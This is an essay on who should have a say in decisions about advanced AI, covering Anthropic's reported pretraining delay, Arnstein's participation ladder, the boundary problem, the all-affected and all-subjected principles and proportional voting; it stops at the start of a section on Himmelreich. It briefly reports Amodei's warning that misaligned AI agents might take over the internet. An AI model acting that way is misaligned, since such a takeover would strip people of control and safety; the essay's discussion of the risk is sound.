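# Who should have a say in decisions about advanced AI

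## The decisions about AI and who takes them now

Governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which AI systems exist, what they do, and what rules bind the people who build and use them. A handful of companies take many of these decisions and governments take most of the others, but the effects reach people in nearly every country. Philosophers, AI researchers, executives and campaigners disagree about who else should have a say, meaning any influence on a decision, from a hearing to a vote or a veto. They disagree most about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time.

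One such decision became public on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. In the key passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) copied to the online forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Alignment is how reliably a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei adds that no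 security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused its launches of new models.

The passage begins "We recently decided", where "we" means Anthropic, and Amodei doesn't mention the company asking anyone outside it. That is weak evidence that it asked nobody, since a company can consult officials or investors without saying so. Anthropic had also begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with employee-like access, but they check the company's practices and report incidents and do not set its pace. The public heard of the delay after Anthropic had decided on it, and had little means of checking it. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving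 its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

The reasons Amodei gives make the pace of AI everyone's concern. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet. He added that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". That January, he had listed AI companies themselves among the risks of AI, because they control large data centres, train the frontier models and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users (reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

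He nonetheless calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal with China. Amodei is the only one of the two who runs a company that can act on his opinion about everyone's safety.

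### Six decisions

"Governing AI" covers at least six decisions, and different people take them.

Each developer decides for itself whether to train stronger models, and how fast. The pace of the whole field depends on the separate choices of rival firms, each of which watches the others. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under his September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, with government support because some such agreements are legally difficult. Those governments would also seek terms with authoritarian ones. His November essay proposes an American law with a speed limit on AI that improves itself. For now, Anthropic sets its own limits. Lotz describes one of them, an experimental rule that the company wait 14 days after training each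 model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

Developers also decide whether and how widely to release a model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options, from models known only to a few developers, through access over the internet, to models that anyone can download and alter. Models and techniques can still spread further than their developers chose. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within a week. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones visual styles, but one person reproduced it on an open model in 11 days.

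A model's developer mostly decides how it should behave, and trains it towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Anthropic publishes the principles it aims for in a constitution, and OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec. Businesses that build products on a model add their own instructions within the developer's limits. The developer can do little to enforce those limits once people can download the model's weights.

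Far more people decide where AI is used. Employers, hospitals, software firms and public agencies each choose whether to adopt a system, and individuals choose whether to use one. The people these systems are used on often have no such choice. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Americans who need those services had no separate vote on whether to introduce it.

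Companies propose sites for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Local authorities usually grant or refuse the permits, and in some American towns residents have voted on the matter directly.

Legislatures, governments and courts decide what the law requires. The European Union adopted a general statute, the AI Act, in 2024. In the United States the states have led so far, and Washington is debating whether federal law should override state laws. Members of Congress have drafted bills on frontier AI, but none has become law. The White House has preferred agreements with companies to legislation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker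 Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". The signatories accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu summarizes the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it "a start".

Legislators could override almost any of the other five decisions by statute, for example by requiring a licence for training, a test before release or a local vote on a building site. Where they leave a matter open, the company decides, and this is still largely the case for training, release and behaviour in the United States. Amodei himself wants the law to do more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him asking for a minimum set by federal law that states may exceed, and for companies to stay liable in court for harm they cause by failing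 to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation.

### From being told to having a veto

People who call for "a say" may want very different amounts of power. The least is being informed about a decision. Consultation is the next level, where the decider asks for opinions but can ignore them. Representation gives a group a seat among those who discuss or decide. A vote counts towards the outcome, and a veto lets its holder block a decision but not necessarily make one.

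The best-known scale of this kind comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) studied federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The officials running these programmes were supposed to involve the residents. She defined participation as power for citizens who had none, and sorted what she found into eight rungs.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What the citizens get |
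| --- | --- | --- |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the seats where decisions fall |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The ability to negotiate and strike trade-offs |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A place to give advice, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A chance to state opinions, with no assurance that they count |
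| 3. Informing | Tokenism | News of plans, rights and options, usually one way |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment for their own supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on a rubber-stamp committee |

Her cases show that the name of a procedure reveals little about how much say it gives people. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning, and held a "vote" on each part of a plan the residents had not helped to write. One item was whether they favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood. Vetoes can mislead too. In the Model Cities programme, Congress gave the final veto over plans to city councils, which kept power away from the residents' groups. Consultation sometimes worked, as it did in Denver, where planners assumed that residents needed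 consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But the residents would have had no way to insist if the planners had not listened.

Arnstein is more critical of opinion surveys. Whoever writes the questions makes part of the decision. Poor mothers, for example, kept telling interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was possible. Arnstein suspects that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option.

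For the general public, Anthropic's announcement of its delay ranks at the low end of the third rung on this scale, because it came after the decision. The outside evaluators in the White House accord do not move the public higher, since they are specialists whom a company allows to check its work.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was crude and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. She also noted that the ladder leaves out the obstacles to participation, including racism and paternalism among officials, and distrust and lack of organization among residents. The ladder ranks arrangements by how much power citizens hold, not by how well they decide. All her examples concern neighbourhoods, where it is fairly clear who the citizens are.

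### What companies mean by "democratizing AI"

AI companies often promise to democratize their technology, but much of what they mean by this falls outside Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratizing AI".

Democratizing use means making AI easy and cheap for many people to use, as when Microsoft set out to "infuse every application" with it. Democratizing development means helping more people build and adapt AI systems, as Stability AI did when it let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Democratizing benefits (the paper speaks of "profits") means spreading the money from AI, for instance through taxes or a "windfall clause". Under such a clause, a company makes a binding promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever reach something like 1% of the world's economic output. Democratizing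 governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI.

Democratic use of AI can conflict with democratic governance of it. A tool that helps chemists find new drugs can also help someone find new toxins, so a public with real influence over governance might vote to let only a few people use it. A company can also widen access without giving the public a say. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world, yet his company decided by itself to give a powerful system to everybody.

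Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wide access is good only if the people it affects would want it. They suggest calling the rest "broad accessibility". That wording seems right, since a billion people can use a chatbot without any of them influencing what its maker trains next. The dispute over who should have a say is only about governance.

### Who are the people?

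If decisions about AI were put to a vote, someone would first have to decide who could vote. Deciding that by vote would require another electorate, which someone would also have to choose. Political theorists call this question of who belongs to the group entitled to decide the "boundary problem", a name the American political scientist Frederick Whelan gave it in 1983. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) quotes his argument that democracy is a method by which a group governs itself, so it presupposes the group. Whelan also argued that people who treat democracy as the only source of legitimate government claim too much for it.

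The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had made the point more bluntly in 1956, when he criticized President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine that peoples should determine their own future. Jennings wrote that "let the people decide" sounds reasonable but was ridiculous, "because the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people" (quoted in Anthony Whelan, *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement*).

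Arrhenius observes that a referendum in Northern Ireland, or in the United Kingdom as a whole, could have endorsed the existing border, but that an Irish nationalist would have dismissed either result because the border itself had determined who could vote. Both sides could be sincere democrats. He also imagines an American referendum on where to test nuclear weapons, in which one site would spread fallout over Americans and the other, near the Mexican border, only over Mexicans. The voters choose the site near the border, which is not undemocratic if existing states are the right electorates.

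Deciding how fast to develop AI presents the same difficulty. The vote could go to Anthropic's shareholders, its customers, US citizens or the world's population, and these four groups could easily give four different answers. If only Americans voted and they chose speed, they might keep much of the economic gain and share the danger with everyone else.

Arrhenius replies to Whelan that democracy is an ideal as well as a procedure. The ideal can include a rule about who should have influence, and people can use that rule to judge real institutions even if nobody could assemble a new electorate for every decision. This answers the charge that democratic theory offers no guidance on who should be included, but it doesn't settle which rule is right or who should vote on a particular decision.

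The debate over who should decide about AI has four competing positions. The first is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it, wherever they live. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. The second is that citizens should decide through their elected governments. Its defenders can appeal to the all-subjected principle, which Valentini defines in *Who Should Decide?* as giving a say to all and only those subjected to a decision. The third is that decisions should be left to the people who understand or build the technology, along with the users who choose whether to adopt it. The fourth, and most demanding, is that nobody may impose a risk on all of humanity without its collective consent.

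## The case for giving everyone affected a say

The all-affected principle comes from a Roman rule about guardians. Under a law of 531, part of the emperor Justinian's Code, guardians who shared responsibility for one ward all had to consent before a court could end the arrangement, because "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Melissa Lane, a political theorist, traces the maxim through later law in *Part III* (Fung and Gray, 2024) of a collection of essays on the principle. Roman law also gave everyone who used water from an aqueduct a hearing on certain decisions about managing it. In medieval England, the maxim supported the view that all must consent to extraordinary taxes in an emergency.

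Medieval lawyers weakened the maxim as they extended it. If a case needs everyone's approval, one person can stall it by failing to appear, and some people with rights at stake were overseas or in the Holy Land. The English jurist Bracton therefore required courts only to summon everyone concerned to a hearing, which gave them a chance to speak but not a veto. He also dropped the word "similarly" from the maxim so that it could cover people affected in different ways. Lane points out that the Roman guardians already had legal rights over their ward, and the maxim only set a procedure for exercising them. This limit matters for modern uses, because the maxim was never a rule for working out who had a stake.

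The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern wording in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Fung and Gray (2024) recall in *The All-Affected Principle*, their introduction to the collection, that Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. Soon afterwards he listed its troubling implications. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued for the one that sounds most absurd, which is that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

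Fung and Gray illustrate the all-affected principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas tries to cool the climate by shooting sulphur into the atmosphere. Some regions gain and others get worse storms. Nobody in Texas stops him, and people elsewhere have no vote there, so foreign governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers. Under the principle, the whole world should have had a say in his project. A company that trains a frontier model in California raises the same question of whether people elsewhere should have a say.

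### Three arguments for the principle

One argument is that people protect their own interests best. It rests on three premises: people usually know their own interests better than a distant official or executive does, those who hold power tend to neglect people who cannot put pressure on them, and everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. People who have no influence over a decision are therefore likely to fare worse from it than they should. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, gives this as one of two reasons for the principle and cites John Stuart Mill among its earlier defenders.

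The Gates Foundation's work in Botswana is a possible example, which Fung and Gray take from a chapter by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich. The foundation gave about $100 million to treat and care for people with HIV and AIDS. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. The people who bore the consequences had little opportunity to influence the foundation's decisions. The case suggests that well-meaning outsiders can miss a serious harm. It is weaker evidence that patients would have foreseen it. Arnstein's story of the Denver residents who understood their shopkeepers better than the planners did is more convincing on that point.

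This argument treats a say as a means of protecting people, so it doesn't support giving them one where something else would protect them better. The political philosopher Anna Stilz makes this point in her chapter, according to Fung and Gray's summary. Members of a minority such as the Navajo can each have a vote and still be too few to defend their interests by voting, so legal rights may serve them better. Similarly, a translator who loses work to AI might gain more from a guaranteed payment than from one vote among millions.

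Another argument for giving people a say is that it protects them from domination. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". She thought self-determination was part of a good life, so arrangements that deny it to some people are unjust even if those in charge are kind. If companies and agencies now set such conditions through AI, the people living under them need some control in return. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) makes this argument about social media feeds and search engines, which millions of people can hardly avoid, and about public agencies. Civil servants in Dutch municipalities, for example, have often adopted algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that an elected government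 that orders such a system doesn't dominate its citizens, though it may still oppress some of them.

However, being affected is much broader than being dominated. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery suffers a real loss, but her rival doesn't dominate her. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* criticizes arguments for global democracy for not specifying what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. Sean Gray largely avoids this problem in his chapter by tying influence to power over people rather than effects on them. That seems the right response, but the resulting principle is narrower than Dahl's. It clearly covers a benefit claimant whose payments depend on an agency's algorithm, but less clearly a translator whose income falls because a thousand firms have each bought access to the same model.

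The remaining argument is that giving people a say recognizes them as moral equals. An authority that makes decisions about people without hearing them treats their views as not worth having, and so fails to treat them as equals. It therefore owes them a hearing even if it would make the same decision without one. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue along these lines that the Gates Foundation should share influence with its beneficiaries even where its grants do only good.

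Wielinga and Buijsman think this kind of reason should come first in debates about AI. In their view, people affected by an AI system should have a voice in its development and use "even if outcomes aren't improved". Many people who call for public input promise better products or fewer harms. If those were the only reasons, a company that could get equally good results without the public would have no reason to ask.

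### The evidence on being heard

Wielinga and Buijsman's argument draws on psychological research into procedural justice, meaning how fair people judge a process to be. The field goes back to work by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in 1975. Its studies have found that people are more satisfied with a result if the process seemed fair, even when the result went against them. Wielinga and Buijsman stress two features of such processes, "voice" (an opportunity to be heard) and "benevolence" (a decision-maker's visible willingness to consider people's needs).

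In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested related ideas on an algorithm. They asked 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven, to divide snacks and drinks worth between one and five dollars each. Participants entered how much they wanted each item into Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions, and kept whatever they ended up with. They rated the fairness of the result on a seven-point scale three times: after the algorithm divided the goods, after the researchers explained how it worked and showed everyone's preferences, and after the group had a chance to discuss and change the division.

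Explaining the division had mixed effects. Some people thought more highly of it once they saw that others had wanted different things, while others learned that someone else had done much worse and rated it lower. The chance to change the result had a more consistent effect. Only 22% of the groups used it (Wielinga and Buijsman round the share that did not to 80%), yet all the groups considered the algorithm's division fair after they had been free to change it.

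The obvious explanation is that people value control for its own sake, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may also have accepted the procedure because they saw that its outcome was good. One participant said that the division began to feel fairer during the discussion "because there's people behind the words", while 17 said that trying out alternatives had shown them that the algorithm's answer might be the best available. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every group explored the alternatives and discussed them in the same final stage.

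Lee and colleagues note other limits. The experiment involved a single low-stakes decision in a laboratory, and few people would care about a chocolate bar as much as they care about a job. The groups also had complete control over the outcome, which belongs at the top of Arnstein's ladder. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for consultations in which a company listens and then does as it likes.

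Earlier studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that letting people express their opinions raised their sense of fairness even after the decision was final. In the snack experiment, 12 participants blamed bad results on how people had entered their preferences and not on the algorithm. The researchers warn that interactive tools can create an illusion of fairness, which a company could exploit by holding hearings that change nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman would not count such hearings as giving people a voice, because they require decision-makers to take what people say seriously. They would also pay participants, particularly those from disadvantaged groups, whose knowledge might otherwise improve a company's product for free. The studies establish that people care about how an authority treats them, but whether it owes them a hearing is a moral question, and the argument that it does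 depends on the premise about equal standing.

### Six choices within the principle

People who accept the all-affected principle can still disagree about nearly every practical question. Fung and Gray identify six points on which versions of the principle differ.

| Point of difference | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is deciding | Governments only | Companies, charities, associations and individuals as well |
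| What counts as deciding | Explicit choices, such as a law | Also the agendas, resources and power that limit the choices |
| Form of influence | A vote | A hearing, a protest, a union, or a duty on the decider to review effects |
| Share of influence | Equal for everyone above some threshold | In proportion to how much the decision affects each person |
| Effects that count | Any possible effect on any interest | Effects on basic rights or other vital interests |
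| Job of the principle | A warning sign that something may be wrong | A yardstick for institutions, or the foundation of democracy itself |

The choices depend on one another. Goodin counts every possible effect and gives a vote to everyone who might be affected, which produces a worldwide electorate for almost every decision. If the same people were given only a hearing, or a published review of the consequences, a government or a large company could organize it.

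Dahl wrote about governments, and Goodin's chapter covers only governments too. Most of the other chapters in the collection extend the principle to companies and other private bodies. Fung argued for this extension in 2013 by answering two defences of limiting the principle to governments. The first is that only the state can back its decisions with force, so only its decisions threaten freedom enough to call for a vote. Fung replies that an employer can restrict a worker's choices just as much. The second is that citizens can protect all their important interests by electing a government that regulates everyone else. Fung treats this as a factual claim and doubts that it still holds, because firms and money cross borders, governments contract out many of their services, and unelected agencies write many of the rules.

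Wielinga and Buijsman apply similar reasoning to the European Union's AI Act. Every citizen affected by it could vote in a country that helps make EU law, but such a law leaves many choices open. If a law allowed only generative AI systems that watermark their output, voters would not necessarily have agreed to let employers replace translators with those systems. The point is stronger in the United States, where Congress has left decisions about training, release and behaviour largely to the developers. This only partly supports Fung's view, though, because Congress may still be able to act, and people who trust elected governments would rather press it to do so than create a new way for the public to influence the companies.

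Markets give people some influence over companies, but often in the wrong proportions. Thomas Christiano, in his chapter of *Part III*, discusses Karl Marx's observation that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power, because its alternatives are worse. For example, a low-paid restaurant worker needs the job to pay the rent, while the restaurant can manage for a while with one worker fewer. Christiano's remedies include unemployment insurance, unions, and German codetermination, which brings workers into a firm's decisions.

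In another chapter of *Part III*, Carol Gould would give a firm's workers the right to manage it. She would also give a say to people outside the firm who are "importantly affected", meaning that its plans seriously threaten their basic human rights. Depending on the case, they would get a hearing or a full share in the decision.

### Counting votes on a model release

The choice between equal and proportional influence can reverse a decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. They take a person's stake to be the difference the decision makes to how well that person's life goes, so strong feelings alone do not justify extra power.

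Suppose a company must either release a translation model now or delay it for a year. The decision affects 1,000 people, and everyone votes for their own interests.

| Group | People | Stake of each | Preference | Equal votes, stake of 1 or more | Equal votes, stake of 2 or more | Votes in proportion to stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occasional users | 700 | 1 | Release | 700 | 0 | 700 |
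| Small exporters | 200 | 3 | Release | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Translators | 100 | 15 | Delay | 100 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Result | | | | Release, 900 to 100 | Release, 200 to 100 | Delay, 1,500 to 1,300 |

Equal votes let 900 people with little to lose impose a heavy loss on 100. Raising the voting threshold from 1 to 2 shuts out the occasional users without changing the result. Raising it to 4 leaves only the translators, who unanimously choose delay. Whoever sets the threshold can determine the result before anyone votes. Proportional votes need no threshold, and every group keeps some influence.

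Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that abstention sometimes has a similar effect under equal votes. If a 40% minority with high stakes faces a 60% majority with low stakes, the minority wins when enough of the majority abstain. The translators could hardly count on that, because they would win only if fewer than one in nine of their opponents voted.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a general result about votes between two options, x and y. I(x) is how well off a person is under option x, and f is a function that can give extra weight to gains and losses among the worse off. Each person gets a number of votes equal to the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)), and casts them for the option that is better for them. Option x then wins exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everyone is greater than the sum of f(I(y)). In the example, delay beats release by 200 points of total benefit.

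Weighted votes also avoid a well-known defect of majority rule, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. They rank all the options on a single scale, so they cannot produce such a cycle. But each pair of options needs its own weights. If the company added a third plan, such as immediate release with a fund for displaced translators, the translators might have only a small stake in the choice between that plan and delay.

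Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even if someone can measure stakes this well, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which side they favour. For example, it may be clear that a release matters a great deal to translators, but unclear how many of them expect it to ruin them and how many expect it to bring in more work.

Measuring the stakes is harder. If each translator's stake were 12 instead of 15, translators would cast 1,200 votes and the company would release the model. But if translators were already badly off, someone who gave losses to worse-off people 25% more weight would raise each stake back to 15, and the vote would again favor delay. Two people who agree on every fact about translators could therefore allot the votes differently because they weigh losses differently.

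Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice. Angell and Huseby object to their way of weighting votes and would base the weights only on how much each decision affects a person. Under either approach, whoever estimated the stakes would hold much of the power, and a company estimating them for its own release could easily get the answer it wanted. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer proportionality as a rough guide rather than a formula, which seems to be the most it can be. Familiar examples of rough proportionality include shareholders voting in proportion to their shares, local councils deciding local matters, and most elections giving outsiders no vote.

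### Nozick's suitors

In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick offered the best-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them has a right to take part in it.

Making influence proportional to stakes doesn't solve this by itself. If the woman's stake is 10 and each of the four suitors has a stake of 3, the suitors can together outvote her 12 to 10 when she wants to marry someone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that basic liberties fit their principle because they mostly protect matters in which only one person has a stake, such as that person's own thoughts. That works for thoughts, but the suitors also have a stake in whom the woman marries.

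The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, has a better answer. He counts only essential interests in self-development (developing one's abilities) and self-determination (governing one's own life, alone or with others). Choosing a spouse is part of self-determination. Letting the suitors vote would impose an essential life choice on another person, which Warren thinks violates the basic point of democracy.

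Joseph Carens, who writes on the ethics of immigration, grants Nozick's point in *Part II* (Fung and Gray, 2024) of the collection, but he adds that the example leaves out the part of the woman's decision that other people had already made. In the early 1970s, the law forbade her to marry another woman. Carens concludes that asking who should have a say is not enough, since some options should be ruled out whoever decides. He gives the example of temporary migrant workers, many of whom might agree to give up basic rights in exchange for admission. Because "desperate people will agree to almost anything", their agreement would not make the bargain acceptable.

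On this view, people's rights limit what any vote may decide, and the all-affected principle applies within those limits. The original Roman principle was similar in that it also assumed existing rights.

An AI developer might claim that, like the woman deciding whom to marry, it may decide alone because its models are its own business. Warren rejects a similar claim made for states, because individuals are what matter morally in a democracy and states exist to serve them. The same reasoning would count against a company. A libertarian could answer that the company's owners are individuals with property rights. The owners do have those rights, but a decision that exposes millions of other people to risk is not a private choice like marriage.

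### Dahl's own doubts

Dahl's objections were more practical. He observed that three people in one city may have the same stake in its schools but different stakes in its zoning rules, so the electorate would have to change with the question. He also noted that American government already worked partly this way. The New York metropolitan region had 1,467 distinct political entities, and the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government.

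Gould thinks that regrouping people for each decision would undermine their equality as citizens and raise the boundary problem every time. She would keep equal votes for members of a community or firm and apply the all-affected principle to outsiders its decisions affect. This is less tidy than using one principle for everything, but it preserves the equality that makes ordinary elections worthwhile.

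Dahl also asked whether people who pay more tax should get more voice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can say no, because they measure stakes by how lives go, not by money. A tax of $1,000 can matter far more to a poor family than to a rich one. They regard everyone's stakes in general elections as roughly equal, which justifies equal votes. But in the past, the people who measured stakes gained from the result. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge, old voting systems that excluded people without property rested partly on the idea that only taxpayers had a stake in politics.

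His last doubt came from a friend in Latin America, who said half seriously that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Fung and Gray concede that this would add billions of voters and severely dilute the votes of US citizens, but they also think people abroad have good cause to complain about American military, economic and environmental policy.

Warren argues that giving everyone affected a say would require a worldwide electorate only if being affected in any way entitled a person to an equal vote. A say could instead be limited to people whose essential interests are at stake, and it could take forms other than voting. Someone abroad, for example, could have legal standing, representation by an advocacy group, or a place in an international body that deals with a single problem, such as trade or climate change.

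A more modest reply is to treat the principle as what Fung and Gray call a "tripwire". If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no means of influencing it, something may be wrong and someone should investigate. The remedy might be a right, a payment or a treaty, and need not involve a vote. This version is the hardest to refute but promises the least. A translator in Lima could invoke it against an American AI company and be entitled only to an inquiry.

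Restricting the principle to weighty interests works well for most decisions about AI. It gives few people a claim over a chatbot's tone, and a larger but still limited group a claim over software that screens job applicants. It narrows the group much less when the decision is whether to train a more capable frontier model. Any list of essential interests includes staying alive and safe, so if Amodei's warning about misaligned agents is reasonable, even the restricted principle gives nearly everyone on Earth a claim.

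## The case for leaving it to elected governments

Democratic countries already have a way for the public to influence powerful technologies. Citizens elect legislators, who pass laws, fund agencies to enforce them, and lose their seats if enough voters object. Defenders of this route would use it for AI too, and see little need for a worldwide electorate or public panels inside companies. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, describes the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s toy that came with real uranium. Buying the kit gave families no say in nuclear policy, which the government decided.

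Elected governments already have electorates, so nobody has to draw up a new one or measure each person's stake in every decision. They can also compel a company to obey, which a citizens' panel cannot do.

### Being bound and being affected

One theoretical basis for this position is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to the people a decision binds or coerces. Valentini distinguishes two versions. In one, a government subjects people to a decision when it threatens sanctions to force them to act. In the other, it only has to issue authoritative commands to them. Everyone within a state's territory is subject to its laws in both senses.

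Suppose a taxi driver loses a third of her fares to a new ride-hailing app, which nobody requires her to use. The government does require her to record her working hours with a different app, which takes five minutes a day, and it fines drivers who switch that app off. Under the all-affected principle, she has a much stronger claim to influence the ride-hailing app, because it affects her far more. Under the all-subjected principle, she is entitled to a say only over the compulsory app, and she already has that say if she can vote. If she wants protection from the ride-hailing company, she must persuade legislators to regulate it.

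Like the ride-hailing firm, a company that trains a frontier model may expose people to danger, but it usually doesn't command them to do anything. On this view, the public is entitled to a say in the laws that permit, license or forbid the training, but not in the company's own decision.

Valentini doubts that subjection can be a general rule. If a stranger tries to enter her apartment against her will, the police may keep him out by force, even though he had no say in the decision. Teachers have authority over their pupils without letting them vote on the exam. A defender can reply that these cases involve settled rights, and that people should help decide the limits of rights that reasonable people dispute. Valentini answers that losing one's options can damage autonomy as badly as a threat. The taxi driver's losses support this, since a small fine would restrict her life much less. Valentini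 also finds it unclear how people who voted against a law keep their autonomy when the state enforces it on them. In her view, taking part mostly shows that they have equal status and helps them feel that the institutions are theirs.

Another chapter in the same collection, *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), rejects coercion as the test altogether. It argues that democracy should regulate social power, meaning the ability to make people act differently because of a group's shared beliefs. Shame and ostracism can enforce a norm without a law. By this standard, colleagues who all expect each other to use AI exercise power over someone in the office who would rather not. That is a fair description of many workplaces, but the standard would also subject an enormous number of customs to democratic control.

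### Solidarity

The political theorists David Miller and Sarah Song offer a different defense of a bounded electorate, arguing that democracy depends on solidarity. Voters have to trust each other enough to accept defeat, make sacrifices for strangers and listen to opponents, and they are more likely to do so within a lasting political community. Song adds that a state protects the rights that make citizens political equals. An electorate that changed with every decision would have little time to build this trust or establish these protections.

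The argument applies to AI because regulating it creates losers. If a country taxes AI firms to support displaced translators, or delays a medical AI system to test it, some people give something up for the safety or income of others. They may accept the loss if they expect others to do the same for them later. A worldwide electorate assembled for one model release could not give them that assurance, because it might never make another decision.

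Valentini discusses a related idea, the affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. She thinks such ties are irrelevant in principle to who deserves a say, but that they indicate where democratic institutions are likely to work, because those institutions need mutual trust, understanding and some common interests. That seems the right way to use the solidarity argument, as a reason to hold elections within states rather than as proof that outsiders have no claim. The necessary trust can also extend across national borders, since the European Union adopted its AI Act for 27 countries.

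### Valentini's way past the principles

Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for one rule about who gets a say. She separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. When a university hires a lecturer, the candidates have the most at stake, but it would be absurd to let them vote. The whole department might choose, or a committee, or a committee with outside experts. A vote of the whole department gives more people a sense of ownership but may end in stalemate if the department is divided. The best procedure depends on the department and on the purpose of hiring, which is good teaching and research.

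Valentini treats democracy as a family of institutions, with universal suffrage, free elections and broadly majority voting, that needs a justification like any other arrangement. Where it works, it serves values such as equality, peace, security and respect for basic rights. Introducing it in a country with deep divisions and no mutual trust may harm those values. She would therefore ask whether judges' power to strike down laws protects the values that justify elections, and she considers it unhelpful to ask whether the judges are "democratic". An unelected regulator's power to block an AI model would also have to protect those values to be justified.

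Valentini argues that people's interests usually bear more on how a decision is made than on who makes it. An elected government could decide whether to license a frontier model, provided it took seriously the interests of people who cannot vote for it. This view is more flexible than either principle but less definite, because people disagree about which values matter most, and someone has to judge which institutions serve them. Part of the boundary problem therefore remains. Her argument supports elected governments only as long as they serve those values better than the available alternatives.

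### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes the best-known case against adding new forms of participation. He argues against the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The article appeared ten months before ChatGPT's release, and some of its premises fit the systems of that time better than they fit frontier models.

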